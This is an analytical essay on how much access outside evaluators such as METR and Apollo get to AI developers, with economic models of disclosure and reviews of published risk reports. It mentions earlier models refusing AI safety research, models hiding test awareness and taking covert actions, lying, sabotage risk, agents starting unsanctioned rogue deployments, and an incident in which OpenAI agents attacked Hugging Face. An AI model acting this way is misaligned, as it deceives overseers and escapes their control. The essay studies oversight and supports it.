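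Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from these terms. It wrote the piece with AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. But the evidence comes largely from developers' reports and from joint work with one developer, so it doesn't depend on Apollo's word alone.

Apollo advises evaluators to assume that a model's awareness of being tested always affects black-box results. This advice is best understood as a precaution, because it goes somewhat further than the evidence. Removing o3's thoughts of being tested nearly doubled its rate of covert actions. If that were the only distortion, an evaluator could compensate by running about twice as many tests. A model that concealed a fault completely would be far more dangerous, but these experiments don't show a model doing so.

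Logs of real work are also a partial alternative to white-box access, because a model is less likely to treat real work as a test. White-box access matters most before anyone has used a model, when no such logs exist and the company is still deciding whether to use it.

### How much access is enough?

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each additional resource helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied each probe's size, how much of the audited model it could see and how many queries it received. How much each resource helped depended heavily on what they asked the probe to find.

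In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this task. Giving sufficiently large probes more queries reduced the estimate's error by 0.04 to 0.10, while giving them access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the unfairness is in the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

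In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Here the score was the chance that a probe would rate a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes that saw only the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to some of the model's internal layers added more. An auditor who sees only final predictions therefore can't detect this kind of falsification just by asking more questions.

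The third task was detecting lies told by four language models. Probes given 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers reached 0.90 on the same kind of score. With one internal layer, they reached 0.92 using just 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Further layers added very little on average. A company could therefore withhold much of a model's internal activity without weakening this particular audit much.

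But the probes did badly on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More access made the results worse for some lies, possibly because the probes had learned details specific to their training examples. This is also a problem for Apollo's case, because an evaluator with access to activations may still miss a form of deception that nobody has trained a detector to find.

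The first two tasks used tiny models and artificial data. The largest language model had 72 billion parameters, and in the main lie-detection test the researchers had instructed the models to lie. A better probe might have achieved more with the same access. The experiments also left out training data, deployment logs and internal documents. They are good evidence that different audits need different access, but they can't show how much access an embedded evaluator needs.

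### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which a correct finding about one system can still lead a reader to rely on a wrong conclusion. The company's main product may be well controlled while an internal research model has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. Or the company may add a tool or relax a filter after the audit, so that the findings no longer describe the system people use. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rate how far an audit rules out such errors. Their own cost estimates are very uncertain.

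| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, visible reasoning, some internal information | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that need skilled testing; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
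| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, computing records, incident history, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion or deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
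| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody anticipated |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the first two levels, auditors can find mistakes, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year if companies invested in it, and described AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. METR's current access at Anthropic goes well beyond what AAL-1 requires, but the level also depends on what the auditors check and for how long.

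These levels are a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that audits at AAL-2 catch more than audits at AAL-1. But the reasoning behind them is sound, because an auditor who has never seen the company's list of training runs has no basis for saying the list is complete.

### The security cost

Each additional outsider with access is another person someone could steal a model from. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues cite this case in their study for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including staff from AI companies, and rated the dangers of different kinds of access, though they describe the ratings as indicative. Google supported the project.

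They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because someone could use it to remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. Reading the weights creates a high risk of theft. Training data could help a rival reproduce the model's abilities. Even ordinary queries carry a medium risk of theft by imitation. Evaluators' test results need protection too, because an attacker may learn from them which safeguards fail.

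The proposed safeguards are familiar from other industries, but some make the evaluator's job harder. A supervised reading room keeps documents from leaving the building, but evaluators must travel to it, may be unable to copy evidence for colleagues to check, and work where the company can see what interests them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, but the rest must then trust their colleagues' account of it.

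If outsiders work on company devices, the developer can record which files they open and prevent copying. But evaluators may then have to put their private tests on a machine the developer controls. If the developer learns what the tests contain, it could train the next model to pass them. Alternatively, evaluators can run white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This protects the weights well, but evaluators can perform only the operations the developer has built into the interface.

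Another common rule gives evaluators only the information they need for an agreed task. That limits the damage from a leak, but an evaluator can't ask for the records of a model they don't know exists. Gomez and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which only the company's internal auditors see the most sensitive material, and outside specialists rely on checklists or validated answers. The outsiders then depend on the company's employees for the evidence that most needs an independent check.

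Time limits are perhaps the easiest safeguard for a company to apply. Accounts can expire automatically, so nobody can use a forgotten password months later. However, Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, and often find only obvious weaknesses. They also want evaluators to keep access to the same version of a model after the company replaces it, because otherwise outsiders cannot repeat a test whose result the company disputes.

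## Why would access change what a developer does and discloses?

An evaluator can learn a great deal inside a company without changing what the company does or publishes. To help explain when that happens, this section draws on economists' work on when a seller will admit that a product is poor, and when someone who would gain by breaking a rule will keep it. Their papers don't concern AI, and the scores and sums of money used for AI developers below are only illustrations.

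### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled but can't lie about its contents. A sensible buyer assumes an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer reads "at least six" as exactly six. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, even if the seller is a monopolist who will never deal with the same buyers again.

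Suppose AI developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each has evidence of its own score. Suppose also that readers assume a developer that stays silent has the average score of all the silent ones. If only developers above 80 publish their evidence, the silent ones average 40, so a developer with a score of 60 gains by publishing. Once everyone above 40 has published, the silent average falls to 20, and developers between 20 and 40 gain by publishing too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students deciding whether to reveal their grades.

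In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide data about a product but can't misreport them. He described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". He also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In that case, the salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Readers could draw the same conclusion about a developer that publishes only some of its tests, but only if an evaluator who has seen the logs tells them there were more.

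The unravelling argument requires that buyers can check what the seller tells them. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model is closer to the doctor's. The claim becomes easier to rely on once an evaluator has tested the monitoring and read its records, so evaluators may need access before unravelling can start.

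Buyers must also care enough about quality to pay for it. Much of the harm from an unsafe AI model could fall on people who never bought it, so a customer may not pay more for a model just because its developer is less likely to lose control of it. If so, the developer loses few sales by staying silent, and the pressure to publish has to come from regulators, investors or its own staff. This is probably the weakest point in applying the theory to AI.

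### When silence has an innocent explanation

Milgrom acknowledged that his result assumes buyers can tell when a seller is concealing something. He suggested a model in which they can't, but didn't explore it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't hurt the business. One of his answers was that a manager may have no information and can't prove it. Dye later explained in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015) that a seller with bad news can then "pool" with sellers who know nothing. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (2024) calls this problem "the ambiguity of silence".

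To see how much this matters, let p be the share of developers with no evidence about their safety score, and let T be the score below which developers with evidence stay silent. A developer with a score of exactly T must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent. So T must equal the average score of all the silent developers. They fall into two groups:

- Developers with no evidence make up a share p of all developers and average 50.
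- Developers hiding a score below T make up a share (1 − p) × T/100 and average T/2.

Setting T equal to the average across both groups gives:

T = [50p + (1 − p)(T/100)(T/2)] / [p + (1 − p)(T/100)]

Multiplying out gives (1 − p)T² + 200pT − 10,000p = 0, and the positive solution is:

T = 100√p / (1 + √p)

If 20% of developers have no evidence, T is about 31. Out of 100 developers, 20 have nothing to publish and about 25 hide scores that average about 15. Together, the silent developers average about 31, so a developer with a score of 25 prefers to stay silent.

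Now suppose outside assessment gives evidence to most of the developers that lacked it, so that only 5% have none. T falls to about 18, and about 22 developers in 100 stay silent, down from 45. The number hiding a bad score falls from about 25 to 17, even though 15 more developers have a score they could hide. Developers scoring below that threshold still say nothing, but those scoring between 18 and 31 now publish results they would previously have withheld.

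This explanation fits some questions better than others. A developer could plausibly lack good evidence on whether its models misbehave during internal deployment, but it could hardly claim never to have tested whether its flagship model can write malicious code. Smith thinks the cost of disclosure is a more likely reason for silence when managers clearly have the information. In a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, publishing costs the seller a fixed amount, c. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the threshold for publishing becomes 2c. A developer that would reveal trade secrets worth 10 points by publishing therefore stays silent if its score is below 20. An evaluator who reads the secrets in private and publishes only a conclusion might cut that cost to 3 points, which would lower the threshold to 6.

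The exact thresholds shouldn't be taken as predictions. Smith cites research finding that managers forecast bad news more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear that investors will sue if bad news comes out late.

### How a silent exit restores the excuse

A silent exit lets a developer leave an assessment without anybody telling the public. METR has offered one in a pilot. This option makes developers more willing to take part, but it also lets them again use the excuse that they have no evidence.

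Suppose an assessment gives a developer a score of 10. If everybody knows the assessment took place, readers know that the developer has evidence and take its silence to mean a score of 0, so it does better to publish. If it can leave quietly, it does, because readers can't distinguish it from developers that nobody assessed, and in the first example above they assume a score of 31.

The effect on readers can be large. Suppose assessments have cut the share of developers without evidence to 5%, but readers haven't heard about the assessments and still assume 20%. Developers go on hiding every score below 31, so the public sees no more of the bad results even though more evidence exists. About 34 in 100 developers are now silent. Their true average is about 20, and readers overrate them by roughly 10 points.

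A public list of the assessments that evaluators have started would correct much of this without revealing any findings. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that firms withhold steadily less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. The same reasoning supports METR's demand that developers disclose redactions, which at least lets readers know that evidence exists.

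Outsiders can also draw out more information by publishing part of what they know. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, found that managers who have withheld information may release it after investors learn bad news from somebody else, to show that things are less bad than they fear. In the example where 20% of developers lack evidence, suppose an evaluator reports that one developer's score is no higher than 20, and the developer knows it is 15. Before the report, the developer gained by staying silent because readers would assume its score was 31. Now they would assume it was only about 6, so the developer publishes the 15.

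### When breaking a promise pays

Access can also change what a developer does before anybody publishes anything. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated the probability of discovering an offence and the size of the punishment as things a government can adjust. If a developer cares only about its expected gains and losses, it keeps a safety commitment when:

chance of inspection × chance of detection × loss if found > gain from the violation

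Suppose a developer could save $5 million by running an experiment on its internal coding model without the monitoring it has promised. There is a 50% chance that evaluators will examine that model. If they do, they can only send it prompts, so they have a 10% chance of discovering that the monitoring was off. Discovery would cost the developer $50 million. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × $50 million, or $2.5 million, which is less than it would save, so it goes ahead.

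If the evaluators can read the monitoring logs, their chance of detecting the violation might rise to 60%. The expected loss is then $15 million, so the developer keeps its promise. In this example, any detection rate above 20% would be enough to make the developer do so. Access that raised the rate from 2% to 15% would help the evaluators considerably but wouldn't change the developer's decision.

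How much a developer loses when it is caught breaking a promise depends heavily on whether the finding is published. A voluntary agreement usually has no fine attached, so the developer would instead lose customers, staff or political goodwill if people found out. If the evaluators can report only to the company's managers, discovery might cost the developer $5 million instead of $50 million. With a 30% chance of discovery, the expected loss is then $1.5 million, and the developer breaks its promise despite the deeper access.

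When the chance of detection is low, the penalty must be very large to deter sellers from hiding bad news. Dye considers sellers who hide bad news and, if caught, must pay damages in proportion to what buyers overpaid. If the chance of discovery is 10% and the seller keeps the overpayment, hiding the news remains profitable until damages exceed ten times the overpayment. Dye also finds that, over a wide range of cases, larger damages make sellers disclose less, because buyers who expect compensation will pay a silent seller more. This effect matters less for AI safety, because most people whom an AI accident might harm have no such claim to compensation.

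### Moving the violation out of view

Displacement is the shift of misconduct from observed places or activities to unobserved ones. Suppose the same developer could run its experiment on a research model instead of the coding model. The research model suits the experiment less well, so running it there without monitoring would save only $4 million. At first, the evaluators can only send prompts to either model, and the expected loss is $2.5 million in both cases. The developer prefers the coding model because it would gain $2.5 million there, compared with $1.5 million on the research model.

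The evaluators then get the coding model's logs but not the research model's. The developer no longer benefits from violating the commitment on the coding model, so it moves the experiment to the research model, where a violation is still worthwhile. The evaluators now find perfect compliance in the area they know best, while the violation continues on the research model.

A less thorough check of both models would work better. If the evaluators had a 25% chance of detecting a violation on each model, the expected loss would be $6.25 million for either one, and the developer wouldn't run the experiment without monitoring on either. Evaluators could also keep their 60% detection rate and choose at random, after the event, which model's logs to read. That would halve each model's chance of inspection, but the expected loss would still be $7.5 million for either one.

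The theory therefore gives a reason to worry about agreements that fix the scope in advance, as OpenAI's agreement with Apollo does. METR can choose what to investigate within one of OpenAI's training runs, which makes displacement harder inside that run but not outside it. Neither agreement is evidence of displacement at OpenAI. Studies of inspectors in other fields are a better source of evidence on whether displacement happens.

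Staff can also neglect unobserved work without breaking any rule. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, study employees who divide their effort between several tasks. Rewarding the tasks that an employer can measure draws effort away from the others. This helps explain why an employer may sensibly pay a fixed wage even when output can be measured well and employees respond strongly to incentives.

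A safety team might spend 50 hours on tests that evaluators will repeat and 50 hours looking for dangers nobody has thought of. Suppose the benefit of each task equals the square root of the hours spent, so that each extra hour helps less than the last, and the total benefit is 14.1. If a coming assessment leads the team to spend 80 hours on the tests and 20 on the search, the benefit from the tests rises from 7.1 to 8.9. The total falls to 13.4, but an outside report that covered only the tests would show an improvement.

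Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013), in *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, apply similar reasoning to what companies publish. They call information "hard" if a company can disclose it and "soft" if it can't. More disclosure leads managers to improve the hard information at the expense of the soft, for example by cutting investment. Publishing more can therefore do harm even when publishing is free.

### Changes that need no penalty

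A developer may be wrong about its own model and welcome the correction. Suppose its staff miss one serious flaw in five, and outsiders would catch half of those. Together they would miss one in ten. The developer has good reason to fix the flaws that either group finds, whether or not the outsiders are allowed to publish. But this depends on the outsiders looking in different ways, because if they repeat the company's own tests, they will tend to miss the same flaws.

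Access can also help staff who are already worried. A safety researcher who wants to delay a release may be one of many people in an internal argument, and a manager can overrule them without explaining why to anyone outside. If an embedded evaluator has asked about the same problem, the manager has to expect that someone will ask for an explanation. That makes the problem harder to ignore, even if the evaluator knows nothing the researcher didn't. This can work without publication, particularly if the evaluator reports to the board, but staff and evaluators have to be able to talk to each other. Access can't help in this way where nobody in the company shares the evaluator's concern.

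It is hard to know whether access caused these changes, just as it is with the fixes that followed the government institutes' tests. A researcher who won an argument might also have won it without external access.

### Keeping fewer records

Access can also make a developer record less. If staff expect outsiders to read their messages and test logs, they may discuss problems by phone, delete logs sooner, or avoid a test whose result would be awkward. In the monitoring example, if the developer stops keeping useful logs, the evaluators' chance of detecting a broken promise falls from 60% back to 10%, and the developer again gains by breaking its promise, even though the evaluators have more access than before.

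Avoiding tests also restores an innocent explanation for silence, because more developers really have nothing to publish. If the share of developers without evidence rises from 20% to 40%, the score below which the others stay silent rises from 31 to about 39. Even developers that keep testing can therefore hide more results.

A missing log may mean only that nobody thought to keep it. But if a rule sets out in advance which tests a developer must run and which records it must keep, a missing log counts against the developer, just as a missing label on a box of apples counts against the seller.

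### What each route predicts

Developers with good safety practices have the most to gain from inviting outsiders in. The disclosure theory therefore predicts that developers who admit evaluators will look better than those who refuse, even if access changes nothing. This is a selection effect, in which access appears to have an impact only because the two groups already differed. The routes should also produce different patterns, so researchers can look for each one separately.

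| Route | What should happen | When it should be weak |
|---|---|---|
| Making claims checkable | Developers publish more claims that outsiders have verified | Readers don't care about safety, or can't reward it |
| Removing the excuse of having no evidence | Mediocre results appear as well as good ones; the worst developers stay silent longest | The public doesn't know that an assessment took place |
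| Lowering the cost of disclosure | Outsiders publish conclusions about evidence that companies used to keep secret entirely | The conclusion itself would reveal the secret |
| Fear of detection | Violations fall where detection improves, starting before any report appears | Findings stay private, or discovery costs the developer little |
| Displacement | Compliance improves inside the agreed scope while violations rise outside it | Evaluators cover everything, or choose what to inspect at random |
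| Effort shifting | Measured results improve while other safety work stalls or declines | Evaluators vary what they measure |
| Spotting errors | Developers fix specific flaws soon after outsiders report them, even without publication | Outsiders repeat the company's own tests |
| Support for staff | Decisions change on questions that staff were already disputing | Staff can't talk to evaluators, or nobody inside shares the concern |
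| Keeping fewer records | Logs shrink and staff run fewer awkward tests once access begins | Rules fix which tests and records are compulsory |
| Selection effect | Developers that admit outsiders were already better, and change little afterwards | The law requires every developer to admit them |

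## What has reached the public after outsiders looked inside?

Since October 2025, outsiders have published several reports after getting access to AI developers' private models, records or staff. These reports can give readers new facts, such as the existence of an unreleased model, or an expert's judgement, for example that some risk is low. They can also give checkable evidence, meaning enough of the data and methods for readers to test the judgement themselves. So far, readers have received plenty of judgement, some new facts and very little checkable evidence.

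METR wrote or co-wrote the reports in all four cases described here, so the cases reflect one evaluator's dealings with developers. Another evaluator might have resisted redactions more strongly, or might not have been given access at all.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published its pilot risk report on sabotage in October 2025, together with a review by its own staff and one by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. METR agreed that the risk was low.

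METR based this judgement partly on material that the public has never seen. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic supplied, including the full text of the report, a draft of the internal review, samples from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic used to decide that Claude Opus 4 stayed below one of its danger thresholds. METR published the assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

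Anthropic had to correct at least one of those answers. It first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down a bad intention may just learn not to write it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It also published information on the subject in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the technical document released with that model.

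Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how its internal research was going. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercial information. METR thought both reasons were accurate and that Anthropic had struck a reasonable balance.

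METR asked for a summary of one redacted subject, how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. The final report states that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, but it doesn't disclose the estimate. METR couldn't directly verify the estimate, so it was relying on Anthropic's word, and readers were relying on METR.

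An earlier draft of METR's review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report. The published version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. Readers got a better report, but they could not see how well Anthropic had argued before anyone checked its work.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The first covered the version METR received in February, and the second covered a revised version from March. METR recommended the first to readers because it assessed the report as Anthropic had originally submitted it.

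METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, discusses all five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR pointed out that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that the safety redaction also protected Anthropic's own security. It thought that none of the five passages would have much improved the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. Readers can't check these claims, but they at least know how many passages are missing, where they are and what a critical outsider thought of them.

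Readers know much less about what Anthropic told METR in private. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR withdrew or softened several criticisms because of the answers. For example, Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, and METR originally wanted more analysis of why. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately, so readers learn that there is a good explanation but not what it is. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included such information in its report.

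Some private answers did reveal new facts. METR disclosed that a scan for training environments that encouraged power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of Anthropic's environments. It also disclosed that, because of methodological problems in one of Anthropic's experiments on covert sabotage, the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. METR found this slightly reassuring about the model but slightly worrying about Anthropic's other experiments.

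The most critical review came in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and poorly framed to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), again found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

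This kind of judgement is more useful than simple agreement because readers can see that the conclusion and Anthropic's argument for it deserve different amounts of confidence. Readers can also check much of METR's reasoning about the survey against the public report, though they would probably have needed the individual responses to notice the miscounted answer.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published its joint study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered 16 February to 16 March. METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR (2026) later told its supporters that the depth of access had let it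 put a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed.

That conclusion is a judgement, and readers can check only some of the evidence behind it. METR used published papers and system cards, which anyone can read, and tests of public models, which a well-funded team could repeat. It also used tests of the companies' internal models and the companies' descriptions of their monitoring. Readers cannot repeat those tests or verify those descriptions.

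The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR sent them a near-final draft a week before publication and made minor changes for accuracy or to add information. This improved on earlier arrangements, some of which had required METR to submit its reports for approval. But METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Each company still controlled its own non-public information. Each could also withdraw without the public being told, until it approved the first piece for publication, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company began and left.

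METR marked a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stated that no other redacted information was important to those conclusions. But it acknowledged that companies had also removed interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it had not noted these removals. Its statement about the redactions is therefore another expert judgement. In Anthropic's own report on Opus 4.6, a footnote marked every redaction, so readers could at least count them.

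METR was unusually frank about why it had accepted these terms. It wrote that its dependence on strong working relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It contested relatively few redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety.

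Careful authors cut weak claims that don't matter much. The worry is that METR had its relationships in mind when it did so, which may mean that a claim that might offend a host needs better proof than one that pleases it. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it suppressed a well-supported finding about a serious risk.

The lack of comparisons may have been a bigger loss for readers. A legislator or a customer would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring, but a combined report mostly describes them as a group, which benefits a company with below-average safeguards. METR might not have got all four to take part on any other terms, so readers probably got a report that covers more companies instead of one that ranks them.

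### The investigation at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to Reuters, they spent six, over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had stayed only two days, they would have had to base their published conclusions on seriously incomplete data, perhaps without knowing how incomplete it was.

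The delay may have had an innocent cause, such as the work of collecting the records, but it shows how much the findings of a short visit depend on what the host has gathered by then. The researchers could ask for more when something seemed to be missing, while readers of the report have only the evidence that the researchers selected and OpenAI allowed them to print.

The report came out on 26 August and described how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI redacted non-public information from it. METR and Redwood said they had also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

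Changes of emphasis are harder for readers to allow for than redactions, because a redaction is visible on the page, while readers can't see that a damaging finding has moved from the first paragraph to page ten. There is no evidence that OpenAI's feedback changed the report's emphasis in this way, and some of it may well have made the report clearer. But because the two groups worried about deterring other developers, readers have some reason to suspect that the published tone is milder than the groups would have chosen on their own.

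The report included an appendix on its methods, but Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it left out the researchers' prompts and code. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can. That may be true of the evidence in the report, but without the prompts and code, outside scientists can't repeat the analysis or check whether a different one would have found something else. The investigation did give the public new facts about a serious incident from someone other than the company responsible, and more of the reasoning than a verdict alone would have.

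### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

METR had its deepest access for a report that it published on 5 November 2026, about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints the report in German. METR's staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October to assess whether progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

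Anthropic gave them a great deal to work with. According to the passages that thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes from METR's report, the material included:

- test scores for unreleased models;
- past data on the efficiency of training and on the use of computing power;
- staff numbers, and records of which staff had contributed to progress;
- surveys of how much faster each team thought AI made it;
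- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

METR's team met frequently with two Anthropic researchers whom it considered the best informed on the subject. In a few cases, Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to share.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability based on benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

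METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The wider range seems right, because the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. METR also gave reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently increased again.

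The new facts mostly concern models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its estimate was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi thought the internal models ruled out the view that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thought somebody who saw only the public models could still argue for that view.

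Access therefore helped with a question that outsiders had been arguing about, although the number changed little. Anthropic's 1.7 is well inside METR's interval. It was probably more valuable that somebody outside the company had examined the scores and found the acceleration convincing.

Readers have less information about the cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not responsible. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly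 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the following year. But it was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of several of these bottlenecks, so readers have to judge METR's conclusion without most of the material that led it to change its view.

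This was the most heavily redacted of the four cases. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In return, METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. METR printed a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It also admitted, in the text uncutnews.ch reprints, that the report did not make its evidence transparent and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

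METR carried out this study outside its October agreement for employee-like access, which allows only narrow redactions. Anthropic says the study began well before that agreement. METR's first report under the October terms will be a good test of whether those terms let it publish more evidence.

On the same day in November, METR published its review of the research section of Anthropic's August risk report, having read both the public and private versions. It said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Only someone who had seen both versions could have told readers this. But Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration, so readers have only a rough idea of how much the public version understated it.

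Anthropic allowed this criticism to appear, which supports METR's claim that it could publish its conclusions freely. The headline finding is weaker evidence for this. It was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like hearing that its models are improving twice as fast.

| Case | New facts | Expert judgement | What readers could check |
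|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | A corrected account of pressure on the chain of thought; a miscounted survey answer; a scan that failed on 4% of training environments | Risks are low; redactions were mostly reasonable; one section did not support its conclusion | METR's criticisms of published arguments, but not the private answers |
| Frontier Risk Report | Details of internal AI use and monitoring that the companies approved | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones | Published sources and tests on public models |
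| Investigation at OpenAI | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together | The investigators' interpretation of the incident | The outline of the methods, but not the prompts or code |
| Acceleration at Anthropic | Three unreleased models; faster growth on Anthropic's index | Progress has about doubled, mostly because of AI | Very little beyond the scores of released models |

### Should the evidence be public too?

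In September, six weeks before the acceleration report, Cotra argued for publishing evidence. She thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She most wants outside investigations to provide much more concrete evidence. Readers will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but she doesn't think they should have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

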